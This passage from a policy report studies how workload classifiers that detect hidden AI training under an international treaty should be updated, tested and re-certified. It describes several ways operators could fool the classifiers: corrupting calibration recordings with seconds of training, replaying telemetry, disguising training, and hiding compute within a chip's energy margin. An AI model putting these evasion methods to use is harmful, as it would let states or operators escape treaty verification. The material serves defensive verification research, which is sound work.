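Lowering a classifier's alarm threshold can increase what a company must do under the treaty, even if the treaty's wording stays the same. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each of which causes a false alarm once every 100 days, and the treaty requires it to explain every alarm with records of the job. The company has 100 false alarms a day to explain. If inspectors lower the threshold and each chip now causes a false alarm every 20 days, it has 500. The company may stop running the jobs that cause the most alarms,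 and the lower threshold would then in effect ban work that the treaty permits. Raising the threshold reduces the number of records the company must provide, but it lets a state hide training that inspectors would previously have noticed.

Limits on the two rates in the annex prevent most of this if the parties choose the right rates. The annex should limit the number of false alarms per chip per month as well as the share of five-second windows that the classifier flags. Kimpson's system raises an alarm when three windows out of five are flagged. If the annex limited only the share of flagged windows, inspectors could change this to two out of five and get more alarms from the same windows.

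The false-positive limit should apply to each kind of declared work separately. If one company's service makes up 1% of the permitted recordings, a classifier can flag all of that service's recordings and still have an overall false-positive rate of about 1%. Something similar happened when Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier flagged all of Kimpson's prefill.

A threshold also matters more if an alarm has automatic consequences. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American think tank RAND, suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, particularly where the device that detects a violation could also shut chips down. Under that rule, a faulty update would cause unnecessary questions and visits but could not switch off a data centre.

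### Who may approve an update

A decision rule has to withstand two kinds of bad faith. A cheating state may object to an update because the update would expose its evasion. A rival may propose updates to spy on the other side or burden its companies with alarms. Each of the usual rules handles one of these problems better than the other.

| Decision rule | Cheater that wants to block | Rival that wants to abuse updates |
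|---|---|---|
| Both parties must consent | Succeeds by refusing, or by not attending | Fails |
| Approval unless a party objects | Succeeds with one objection, unless other parties can overrule it | Succeeds only if the other side overlooks the problem |
| Vote on expert advice | Fails if enough parties vote against it | Succeeds if it has enough allies |
| Automatic approval after a test | Fails, unless it can discredit the test | Can do only what the test and the annex allow |

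Outvoting a cheater works in a treaty with many parties. In a treaty between two rivals, every vote on a contested update is a tie, unless both accept neutral members with a casting vote. Great powers are unlikely to let outsiders overrule them about their own data centres. Expert advice is still useful, because it makes a purely political objection more embarrassing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends strong technical expertise within the governing bodies, since AI may change too fast for slower arrangements. (*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the question of which decisions such bodies should take among the subjects for future work.)

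Automatic approval suits changes to the manual. The parties agree once on the signals, the two rates and the test, and any version that meets them goes into use without another decision. Both sides would then try to manipulate the test. A rival could submit recordings of supposed evasions that closely resembled the other side's main customer service, so that a retrained classifier flagged the service. A cheater could submit its disguised training as a sample of permitted work, so that any classifier able to catch the disguise would fail the false-positive limit. To prevent both, inspectors from both sides must witness every recording before it enters the test.

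A classifier could meet both rates and still leak secrets, so spying needs a different defence. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that the verifying government is working with its own companies to steal the inspected side's models and code. The proposed system separates collecting evidence from judging it. Devices on the network record what the chips exchange. The operator keeps these records, and inspectors receive only fingerprints of them, which would reveal any later tampering. Inspectors then choose random samples, the operator loads them into an isolated computer on site, and the computer gives an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand.

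Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to reprogram the screening as rules change, without new hardware. Separating data collection from judgment makes this safer, because an update changes the program in the isolated computer but not the kind of answer it gives. The same arrangement could work for a power classifier, with raw readings staying on site and only alarms leaving. A malicious update could still raise an alarm whenever it detected a job the rival was curious about, so the inspected state would need to examine the code of every update. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft for criticism.

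Joint development might reduce suspicion on both sides. Shih and colleagues consider how China and the United States could advance verification research that both trust. If engineers from both countries built each new version together, neither government could easily claim that the other had tampered with it. But a cheating state's engineers would also learn how the new version worked.

### Making it harder to profit from a veto

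Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body immediately change the caps on computation, the size of cluster that the treaty covers and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the Council's approval. This power does not cover verification methods, although a new way to evade them could also create a sudden emergency.

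Extending this power to classifiers would let inspectors use an update provisionally while governments are still considering it. If the update is faulty, honest operators would have to put up with it for a while. Inspectors can withdraw a false alarm and apologise, but they cannot retrieve a leaked secret. Provisional use should therefore be available only for updates that use the same signals and produce the same kind of output as the current version. Updates that need a new sensor should not be used until governments consent.

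If provisional use of an update ends after 30 days without agreement, a cheater can pause its training, veto the update and resume a month later. A two-year period would let a rival harass the other side's companies for that whole time. Something like 90 days would give the evaluator time to investigate a complaint, though any fixed period gives one side or the other an incentive to wait.

The parties could also restrict the grounds for objecting. A state might have to show that the update would reveal protected information, that it flagged too much of the state's own permitted work, or that the evaluator had departed from the test procedure. Innocent states would then object less often, so an objection would be stronger evidence of evasion. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a state is using an evasion method the update would expose, and that a guilty state would certainly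 object. If an innocent state would object to half of all updates, an objection raises the chance of guilt to about 10%. If the rules reduced innocent objections to one update in 20, an objection would raise it to about 51%.

A cheater that understood this might accept the update and abandon the evasion, which would suit the other parties. The burden falls on states with secret but lawful work, such as military inference. They may not be able to prove that an update flags this work without revealing what it is. The evaluator could run the test inside the state's building and take away only the number of alarms, but it would still need some assurance that the work was lawful.

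Expiry dates could apply to ordinary versions too. If each version lapsed after two years, inspectors could not keep using an obsolete one just because nobody wanted to argue about replacing it. But each renewal would give a cheater another chance to object. The treaty would have to specify what happens if renewal fails, and that default would largely determine who had more bargaining power.

The strictest default is to switch the chips off. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires this when the technical body judges that existing methods can no longer give sufficient assurance. A state that blocked an update would then be shutting down its own data centres, which gives it a strong reason to compromise. However, the draft also lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions, so China or the United States could apparently veto both the update and the shutdown. An automatic shutdown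 would remove the veto over the shutdown, but it would also give each side a reason to propose updates that its rival could not accept.

Extra inspections are a milder default. Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose four times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 25%. Suppose a new evasion reduces the classifier's detection rate to 6%, and the state has hidden its training in one of 20 buildings. If a visit always uncovers training in progress, inspecting four of the buildings at random would bring the total chance of detection to 24.8%, and inspecting a fifth would bring it to 29.5%.

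Five intrusive visits are a heavy burden on an innocent state, so only refusing an update that has already passed the evaluator's test should trigger them. Otherwise a rival could propose an outrageous update to provoke a refusal and get the inspections. The visits would also have to start automatically. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Council, so either founding member could block one on its own territory.

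If an update is blocked, other evidence of compliance would reduce the damage. Baker and colleagues designed their six verification layers so that each, if fully implemented, could verify compliance without the others. But they expect that states could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so for some years the fallback would mainly be whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. A state could introduce these fairly quickly, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

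### From discovery to a new version

The table compares the Chemical Weapons Convention's waiting periods with a possible provisional procedure. It assumes that inspectors discover an evasion on day 0 and that retraining and testing a new version of the classifier takes 30 days.

| Day | Chemical Weapons Convention's periods | Provisional update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors find the evasion | Inspectors find the evasion |
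| 30 | Proposal goes to all parties | New version goes into provisional use |
| 60 | Parties wait for the evaluation | Deadline for objections on stated grounds |
| 90 | Director-General reports | Evaluator reports on any objections |
| 120 | Council makes its recommendation | Technical body confirms the version, or it lapses and extra inspections begin |
| 210 | Deadline for objections | |
| 390 | New version goes into use | |

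If a party objected under the Convention's procedure and the dispute lasted as long as the one over the Western Novichok proposal, the new version would go into use on day 630. If nobody objected and the Council waived the final 180 days, it could go into use on day 210.

In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising a 90-day training run would lengthen it to between 125 and 293 days. Even with the slowest disguise they measured, a state that started on day 0 could finish before day 390, so the Convention's periods would make the classifier nearly useless against any evasion that worked. Under the provisional procedure, inspectors would have a better classifier on day 30, when the fastest disguised run would be about a quarter complete.

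The 30 days for retraining and testing may be optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari could retrain whenever they wanted, but the OPCW's experts take months to add entries to their database of chemical measurements. An evaluator whose staff met twice a year would delay the provisional update far more than the diplomats would. The parties would have to pay for permanent staff and equipment, even in years when nobody found an evasion.

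If the emergency power that Scher and colleagues drafted covered classifiers, the update would also take effect on day 30. It would lapse on day 60 unless both governments approved it, so a cheating state could pause its run for a month and then continue.

### The objection that updates escape ratification

A legislature ratifies a treaty after seeing its text. If officials can later change how inspectors detect violations, companies may face demands that no elected representative has approved. India made a similar complaint when the Chemical Weapons Convention's parties gave the OPCW's staff the power to identify attackers, saying that the decision amounted to an amendment. Critics of an AI treaty would have a stronger case, because monitoring would affect some of the world's largest private companies and a rival government would help write the updates.

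The usual reply is that the legislature ratifies the updating procedure along with the rest of the treaty, which is a good answer if the procedure has firm limits. A legislature that approves a maximum number of false alarms, a list of signals and a right to contest alarms knows roughly the worst that any later version of the classifier can do to its companies. An alarm also creates no new prohibition, because the state's duty is still to refrain from the training that the treaty bans.

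Refusing to delegate would also change the original bargain. A legislature that accepted limits on its own country's AI companies presumably did so because inspectors could check the other side. If the classifier stops working and replacing it requires a new ratification, the country keeps its obligations but loses the assurance it received in return.

The reply is much weaker where the limits are easy to change. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus among its members, without ratification by anyone else. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council need not adopt what they recommend. A state outside the Council would be ratifying a text that the United States and China could rewrite. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want an agreement that can respond quickly to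 changes in AI, and a smaller group of governments can agree faster.

A less drastic arrangement would reserve ratification for the treaty itself and require governments to notify their legislatures of any proposed change to the annex before the deadline for objections. Legislators could then press their government to object in time. The parties could also let the power to update expire every five or ten years unless they renewed it. That would give legislatures regular control over the delegation, but any one of them could refuse to renew it, and the classifier would go out of date again.

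## Finding new evasions and retraining against them

A provisional update could put a better classifier into use 30 days after inspectors find an evasion, but finding the evasion may take much longer. A successful evasion raises no alarm, so a state could rely on one for years while the classifier appeared to work normally. Inspectors therefore need signs of failure that do not depend on the classifier's alarms. The best evidence on this comes from Kimpson, whose signature check caught every episode of hidden training in one test but none after small changes to its recordings.

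### Loud and silent failure

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours, over 62 runs. The declared activities were decode, prefill and leaving the chip idle. The other runs were ordinary training, training under five kinds of disguise, and calculations unrelated to AI. Kimpson fitted the check to one set of recordings of declared work and set its threshold using a separate set made on another day.

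When fitted to all three activities, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows under every disguise, although it had not learned from any of the disguises. To test it continuously, Kimpson scattered 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, through a day's recordings of declared text generation. The recordings cut four episodes short. The check was in alarm during or just after each of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

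These results are less conclusive than they look. The chip was generating text for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. Seeing no false alarms in half an hour is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip. An alarm was already on when 47 of the 188 episodes began, and Kimpson counted those as caught. A classifier trained on labelled data also caught all 188, so the episodes may have been easy to detect. Kimpson did not adapt any disguise to beat this check, and the recordings do not include the light form of training that was hardest to detect in the two earlier GPU studies.

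Kimpson then changed which activities the recordings covered:

| Program learned from | Threshold set from | Threshold | Hidden episodes | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | Caught all 188 | One false alarm, on the idle chip |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | Alarm already on when 164 of the 188 began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | Missed all 188 | No alarms |

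A check fails loudly when it raises alarms on permitted work, which shows inspectors that something is wrong. The version built only from decode recordings failed this way as soon as the chip went idle. A check fails silently when it misses training and raises no unusual alarms. This happened when Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the fit. The program gave idle windows very high scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores of the hidden training.

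Inspectors could easily do this by accident. Suppose operators start a new kind of permitted work and complain about false alarms. The quickest fix is to record the new work and recalculate the threshold without refitting the program. That would stop the complaints but could also let hidden training through.

An operator can deliberately cause a silent failure by training while inspectors make their recordings. The threshold is set so that 5% of the recorded windows score above it. If about 5% of the windows contain training, those windows get the highest scores and the threshold ends up among them. Adding 18 windows of ordinary training to 340 windows of declared work cut the detection rate from 100% to zero for one kind of hidden training, which ran alongside customer service on the same chip. Those 18 windows are 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recording.

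A stricter limit on false alarms makes the recording easier to corrupt. When Kimpson allowed only 1% of the windows above the threshold, four corrupt windows, or 20 seconds of training, had the same effect. At 10%, it took 38 windows.

The check also misses training if the data used to fit the program contains training, because the program learns it as declared work. When full training made up 7% of that data, the check flagged none of a full training run from another day. As Kimpson added more, false flags on declared work fell from 0.6% to zero, so the corrupted check looked better by its false alarm rate. These rates cover only windows that the program had learned from.

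A reference recorded in a single session instead produces obvious false alarms. The four-minute reference flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The full reference, which spanned several days, flagged five of 850 decode windows, each the first window of its run. The test favoured the full reference because it included three of the five runs, but the result supports recording every declared activity on several days.

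### Positive controls

A positive control is training that inspectors run to check that the classifier still flags it. One control would have exposed the silent failure that the idle recordings caused, because the failed version flagged 0.17% of ordinary training and the working version flagged all of it. It would not have exposed the 18 corrupt windows, because the corrupted check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Kimpson concludes that a control has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training it represents does.

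Kimpson ran the side-by-side disguise with target shares of a quarter, a half and three-quarters for training, and the half share was the hardest to tell from declared work. Inspectors therefore cannot find the control that looks most like declared work simply by hiding less and less training. They would have to try each known disguise at many settings and keep the ones that score lowest.

Inspectors could run a control on an operator's own chips without producing a prohibited model, by using a job that does all the calculations of training but discards every update. Some of Kimpson's runs did this, and the check flagged every window of them. The control works best when the classifier reads an outside sensor. If it reads the chip's own telemetry, an operator could pass on honest readings for the control and forge the rest, so the control would test the classifier but not whether the other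 readings are real.

### Separating decay from a bad week

Even a sound classifier will miss some controls by chance, so inspectors need a way to tell whether a rise in misses is due to chance or the classifier is getting worse. They can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control that adds up small excesses over the expected number of misses until the total is significant.

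Suppose inspectors run 100 short controls every week, and a sound classifier misses about five of them. They choose an allowance slightly above the normal number, say six. Each week they update a running total, which cannot fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + misses − 6)

They investigate when the total reaches 9. With invented numbers, ten weeks might look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
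|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier, misses | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decaying classifier, misses | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

Neither classifier missed more than nine controls in any week, so a rule applied to each week separately could not distinguish them. The running total does so in week 8, five weeks after the decaying classifier's last normal result. A higher alarm level would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real decay.

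Inspectors could keep a similar total for false flags. A steady rise would suggest that permitted work has changed. A steady fall also deserves attention, since the Android malware classifiers raised fewer false alarms in the same years that they missed more malware. If the reference was corrupt from the first day, inspectors would see no fall, because they would have no earlier rate to compare.

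Running totals also help to judge the operator's work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* combines evidence from five-minute stretches of a facility's power use. For each stretch, the program calculates the share *p* of permitted stretches that score at least as high, and multiplies a running product by 1/(2√*p*). A stretch with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and a typical permitted stretch multiplies it by about 0.7. The program raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so five stretches in a row with *p* = 0.01 are enough.

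This test worked even when the detector was often wrong. One disguise hid 55% of the individual stretches from the detector, but the running product flagged 68% of the simulated runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. False alarms should stay at about one facility in 1,000 however long inspectors watch, as long as successive stretches of permitted work are independent. In a real facility, they might not be, because the same background job could run for weeks.

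No running total can help if the evasion makes training score exactly like permitted work or is unlike anything in the controls. The total of missed controls would stay near zero while a state used a disguise that nobody had thought of.

### Warnings from outside the classifier

A standing test team assigned to beat the classifier could find some of those disguises before a state uses them. One team will tend to keep thinking along the same lines. Two teams working separately are less likely to miss the same things, and comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many evasions both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 evasions and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's evasions, so it probably finds about half of all the evasions there are, which would make the total about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain.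 The true number is probably higher, because both teams will find the easy ones and a government can spend more than either team.

Random inspections test the classifier against what operators actually do. Inspectors who visit only buildings that raise alarms learn about false alarms but not about missed training, so some visits have to go to buildings that raise none. Visits that find nothing still provide some information. If 5% of buildings were hiding training, and a visit always uncovered training in progress, 60 random visits would have less than a 5% chance of missing all of it. But a state that hid one run among 200 buildings would have a 74% chance of escaping all 60 visits. It could also pause the run when inspectors arrived at the airport.

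Scher and Thiergart describe a check that depends less on surprise. Inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and a job that did not do what the operator declared would give different results. Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre would be very hard to arrange.

Inspectors can search stored readings for periods that scored just below the threshold. This would catch evaders who, like spammers, disguise their workloads only enough to pass, but not a state that had paid for a better disguise. To find that state's workloads, inspectors would first need a hint about what to look for.

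Such hints could come from whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect these to be effective, and note that they have strong precedent and can help to check many kinds of claim. But a disguise may need only a few programmers, whom a government can choose for their loyalty. There are more technicians and electricity planners, and they are more likely to notice that a building is doing more computing than its customers account for. They could tell inspectors that something was wrong without knowing how the disguise worked.

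Intelligence agencies might learn how a workload is disguised from an intercepted message or a defector. Acton (2014) argued in *International Verification and Intelligence* that effective verification ultimately depends on sharing intelligence, although sharing it creates risks for both the agencies and the organisations that verify treaties. Inspectors could act on a tip that a hostile government invented, and the agencies could lose their source.

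### Who would report an evasion

A government that discovers a way past the classifier can report it, which lets inspectors close the gap for everyone, including its rivals. It can also keep the method secret, which would let it cheat later. A government with no plans to cheat should prefer to report, especially if it expects its rival to find the same method. But governments like to keep their options open, and the people who found the method may work for an agency that collects ways to evade detection.

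A government may also learn that a rival is using an evasion and say nothing. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal violations of international rules but hold back because they might expose their sources and methods. In their study of nuclear weapons programmes, they found that after the IAEA became better at protecting the intelligence it received, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The arrangement also gave the states that supplied intelligence subtle leverage over the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to commercial secrets. A cloud company that noticed a customer disguising its training might stay silent to protect such secrets.

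Evasions are easier to report safely than violations. Anyone who reports a violation at a particular building is likely to be asked how they know. If someone reports a way to fool the classifier, inspectors can test it on their own chips without knowing where it came from. The source is still at risk if only a few engineers know the trick, because they would be the obvious suspects. A government might then wait to report the trick until its own laboratory could plausibly claim to have invented it, and the evasion would keep working in the meantime.

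Some reports will be dishonest. A rival could pass off recordings of the other side's customer service as an evasion, or submit hundreds of trivial variations to keep the inspectors busy.

Inspectors could pay people who report evasions, as software companies pay people who find security flaws. Payments would attract independent researchers and perhaps an engineer inside a cheating programme, but they would do little to persuade a government to reveal its own evasions, and the government could offer its engineers more to keep quiet. The payment should depend on how much the evasion lowers the detection rate, because a flat fee would tempt people to report one evasion as several.

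Anyone who pays for evasions must also decide whether to publish them. Rahman and Tajdari invite other researchers to publish evasions that beat their classifier, which is an inexpensive way to improve a prototype. Once a treaty depended on a classifier, publishing an evasion would reveal it to every operator before inspectors had an update. Confidential submission avoids this and protects sources, but outsiders cannot check a secret claim, so a false report is as easy to make as a true one.

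A neutral laboratory that reproduces each evasion would solve that problem. It would accept working code instead of finished recordings, run the code on its own chips and make the recordings itself. It would reject a submission if no model learned anything. The laboratory could first examine the submissions that appear to lower detection the most, so that trivial ones would cause less delay. It would need time, expensive chips, and staff whom both sides trust. Such staff would be hard to find because most people who understand large training runs work for companies in one of the countries concerned. If a treaty can fund only one of the three arrangements, it should choose the laboratory. The laboratory makes the reporter's motives much less important, and payments and confidential reports are both hard to manage without it.

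### From a report to a retrained classifier

Once a report arrives, the work could proceed as follows:

1. The laboratory runs the submitted code and confirms that a model really learns while the current classifier misses it. It also measures how much the disguise slows training, since a cheap disguise is more urgent than one that makes a run take 20 times as long.
2. It records the disguised training on several types of chip, on several days and at several strengths. A classifier that knows the disguise on only one chip may fail to recognise it on another.
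3. It gives part of the recordings to the evaluator before the developers receive any.
4. It puts the rest in the evasion archive.
5. The developers choose a remedy.
6. They retrain the classifier on the whole archive, along with up-to-date recordings of permitted work.
7. Inspectors add the hardest version of the disguise to their weekly controls.

The laboratory should divide the recordings between the developers and the evaluator by whole runs, because neighbouring windows of one run are nearly identical. Suppose it has recorded a disguise on four types of chip, at three strengths, on five days, which makes 60 runs. It could reserve for the evaluator all 15 runs from one type of chip, and the 15 runs at one strength from the other three types. The developers would get the remaining 30 runs, and the evaluator could test whether the remedy works on a type of chip and at a strength that the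 developers have not seen.

For a labelled classifier, retraining on the whole archive prevents a state from returning to a forgotten disguise. But as the archive grows, disguised training will gradually outnumber everything else. The malware studies found that a classifier flags far more harmless programs when most of its examples are malware. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their examples so that rarer classes counted for more, which corrects the proportions but doesn't add variety. If inspectors collect 200 disguises and still have recordings of only three kinds of customer service, the classifier will probably mistake a fourth kind for training.

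Developers train a signature check only on declared work, but they still need the archive for positive controls. When a new disguise defeats the check, they can change its features or threshold, or ask inspectors to record the declared work again.

The nearest precedent for the archive is the OPCW's database of chemical measurements, which also has a smaller edition for use on site (OPCW, 2026). The database's Validation Group can postpone entries, and it has approved seven that were postponed from an earlier meeting (OPCW, 2024). An evasion archive would need a similar holding category for tricks the laboratory cannot reproduce. Retraining on such a trick would be reckless, but the archive should keep it because it may work on a chip the laboratory does not own.

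Only the laboratory, the developers and the evaluator should have the full evasion archive, and inspectors on site should carry the classifier alone. An operator who read the archive would know which disguises to avoid. The chemical database can be shared more widely, because a chemical gives the same measurements whether or not they are in the database.

### Choosing the remedy

The best remedy depends on what the reproduced evasion does to the classifier's scores and to the signal underneath:

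| What the laboratory finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Disguised training still scores above nearly all permitted work, but below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| The scores overlap, but retraining on the new recordings separates them | Add examples |
| The scores still overlap after retraining, but the raw signal contains a trace of training that the program discards | Add a feature |
| The raw signal contains no trace, but a different measurement would | Add or move a sensor |
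| Training and permitted work look alike to every sensor that inspectors may use | Require stricter declarations, and re-run some of the declared work |

Developers should start with the remedies at the top of the table, which take less time and need less approval. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their classifier produces a probability, so a regulator can move the threshold without retraining. Gargiulo and Kulp added a new feature, a rule that detects the optimiser update. A battery that smooths a building's power draw requires a new meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests putting the meter on the battery, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training it hides.

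A retrained classifier almost always recognises the disguises in its new training examples. Testing it on the recordings the evaluator held back from training gives a better idea of whether it will also recognise those disguises when a state uses them in its own way.

### When retraining is the wrong remedy

Retraining does not help when the readings themselves are false. If an operator replays telemetry from an innocent job while running a hidden one, the classifier receives genuine readings of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no amount of hardening will let a classifier detect this, and recommend research on chips that protect their readings from tampering. Retraining on the replayed recordings would make the classifier worse, because inspectors would have to label a genuine recording of customer service as model training.

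Retraining on the same recordings also preserves any mistakes in them. If an operator trained a model during the original session, or inspectors left out an activity, the new classifier will have the same fault. Inspectors have to discard the recordings and make new ones, watching the sessions closely enough to rule out even 20 seconds of training.

Some permitted work resembles training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* gives two examples, servers that only do prefill and large batches of offline inference, both of which can repeat in a regular cycle. Retraining the classifier to accept that cycle would stop the false alarms, but it would also give a cheating operator a cycle to imitate. A list of known harmless cycles for each building has the same weakness. Operators could instead run such work on separately metered chips, where inspectors could check it by other means.

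The hardest case is an evasion that produces the same readings as permitted work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could miss if inspectors knew only a chip's total energy use, the declared work and its number format. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends partly on the numbers it is multiplying, which a meter cannot measure. For Nvidia's A100 GPU, they estimated that a declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Inspectors have to allow for the higher figure, so an operator can run the declared work at the lower one and use the difference for hidden work, which needs as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

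In the worst case for inspectors, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The hidden work, as a share of that capacity, can then be as large as

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than calculation. The total can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. The hidden work also just fits into the 58% of the time that the declared work leaves free.

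This is an upper limit, and the most that Kimpson and colleagues actually hid was 41% of capacity. The declared and hidden work together used the same energy as an honest run of the declared work alone. They matched only the total energy, so a classifier that used the pattern of the current might still have detected a difference. But if an operator also matched the pattern, the recordings would be identical, and new examples could not help a classifier tell them apart.

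Re-running the declared work would let inspectors measure how much energy it needs, which would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.34. If the hidden work also had to be one of two realistic AI calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the limit would fall to 0.071. Both figures depend on knowing the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, since a chip uses more energy per operation at higher speeds. If inspectors don't know the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1 even after they re-run the work. Nobody yet has a method ready to confirm the clock speed of a chip that the operator controls.

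## Re-certifying a classifier after each change

Retraining a classifier, moving its threshold or adding a feature produces a new version, and the evaluator has to decide whether inspectors may use it. If the evaluator approves versions too readily, it may let through one that misses training or raises too many false alarms about honest operators, but if it tests too slowly, inspectors have to keep using a version that a known evasion can defeat. Regulators of security products and medical software scale testing to the size of a change, and drug statisticians have studied how a long series of reasonable approvals can lead to a bad outcome.

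### How much testing a change needs

The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The governments that have signed its recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates, so they had to agree on what happens to a certificate when the product changes. The standard's development board (CCDB) maintains the rules in *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which provides for maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment.

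Maintenance covers minor changes. The developer tests the new version, analyses the effects of the change and sends a report to the national certification body. If that body agrees that the change is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate, usually without new tests by an independent laboratory. Major changes need re-evaluation. An independent laboratory tests the product again, reusing earlier results where they still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate. Re-assessment applies when a product has not changed but attackers have found new methods. The laboratory then repeats the analysis of the product's weaknesses and tries new attacks where necessary.

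Under the rules, maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate was issued. A workload classifier needs re-assessment more often than a smart card does, because a single new evasion can make it useless even if its code hasn't changed.

The board offers no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones. A change to a tiny part of a product can have far-reaching effects, and a bug fix may be minor or major. The evaluator of a workload classifier has an easier task because it can run the old and new versions on every stored recording and compare the scores. If every score is identical, as it should be when inspectors move the program to a faster server, the change is probably minor. The evaluator still has to compare the two versions' code, since a malicious developer could add an instruction that takes effect only on a signal absent from the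 recordings.

The 2021 rules generally let maintenance run for two years. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of version 3.1, lets it run until the original certificate expires, but requires re-evaluation when several minor changes together affect security. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, bases its procedures on the same version (*Assurance Continuity*, 2025). IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, also asks developers who have used maintenance several times to check the total change since the first certified version as well as the latest change.

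The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get approval for a range of changes before they make them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company's plan describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and install them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make these changes without a new application. The guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, so a treaty that copied the idea would have to make the plan itself binding.

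A plan for a workload classifier might let developers retrain it on new recordings with the same features and move the threshold within stated limits, which would need to be set carefully. Kimpson found that the threshold of the signature check could fall anywhere between 0.545 and 0.641, depending on which calibration recordings were used. The lowest score for the hidden training closest to permitted work was 0.658. A plan for that system might therefore let developers raise the threshold to 0.64 and no further.

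The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. A provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 43 exempts changes to a system that keeps learning in use if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A treaty classifier should not keep learning in use, because an operator could teach it to accept training workloads. The treaty could still use advance descriptions for a series of fixed versions.

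In all these systems, the developer does much of the testing. The Common Criteria rules explicitly assume that the certification body has an appropriate level of trust in the developer and its evidence. Rival states could not make that assumption about each other's engineers, so an independent evaluator should run the tests even for changes that an approved plan already covers. The plan would still save the parties from making a new decision on each version.

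| Update | Closest precedent | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Same program on a different server, with identical scores | Common Criteria maintenance | Compares code and scores, and adds the version to the certificate |
| Lower threshold | Change approved in advance | Repeats the tests on permitted work |
| Higher threshold | Change approved in advance | Repeats the tests on evasions |
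| Retraining on new recordings | Change approved in advance | Runs every test |
| New feature | Change approved in advance if the plan describes it, otherwise re-evaluation | Runs every test |
| New type of chip | Re-evaluation | Runs every test on that chip |
| New sensor | Re-evaluation, once governments have approved the signal | Makes new recordings and runs every test |
| No change, but somebody finds a new evasion | Common Criteria re-assessment | Tests the current version on the evasion |

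A threshold change needs fewer tests because it can increase only one kind of error. Lowering the threshold cannot make the classifier miss more training, because it still flags everything it flagged before and perhaps more. Raising the threshold cannot cause new false alarms.

A treaty should be stricter than the Common Criteria about new chips. The Common Criteria usually treats new hardware beneath a certified product as a minor change if the interface stays the same. But a workload classifier's input signal comes from the hardware, so a new chip may change that signal even if it runs the same software.

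### Five tests in order

Retraining can change every score that a classifier gives, so the evaluator should run the following tests on each retrained version:

1. Run the new version on permitted work, using recordings from several days that the developers have not had, and count the false alarms for each kind of work separately.
2. Run it on every evasion in the archive, to check that learning new disguises has not made the classifier worse on old ones.
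3. Run it on evasions that the evaluator has held back from the developers, including some families of disguise that they have never seen.
4. Run it on types of chip that have come into use since the last certificate, with both permitted work and disguised training.
5. Give a complete copy of the new version to expert testers and let them try to beat it.

Permitted work comes first because a classifier that labelled everything as training would catch every evasion.

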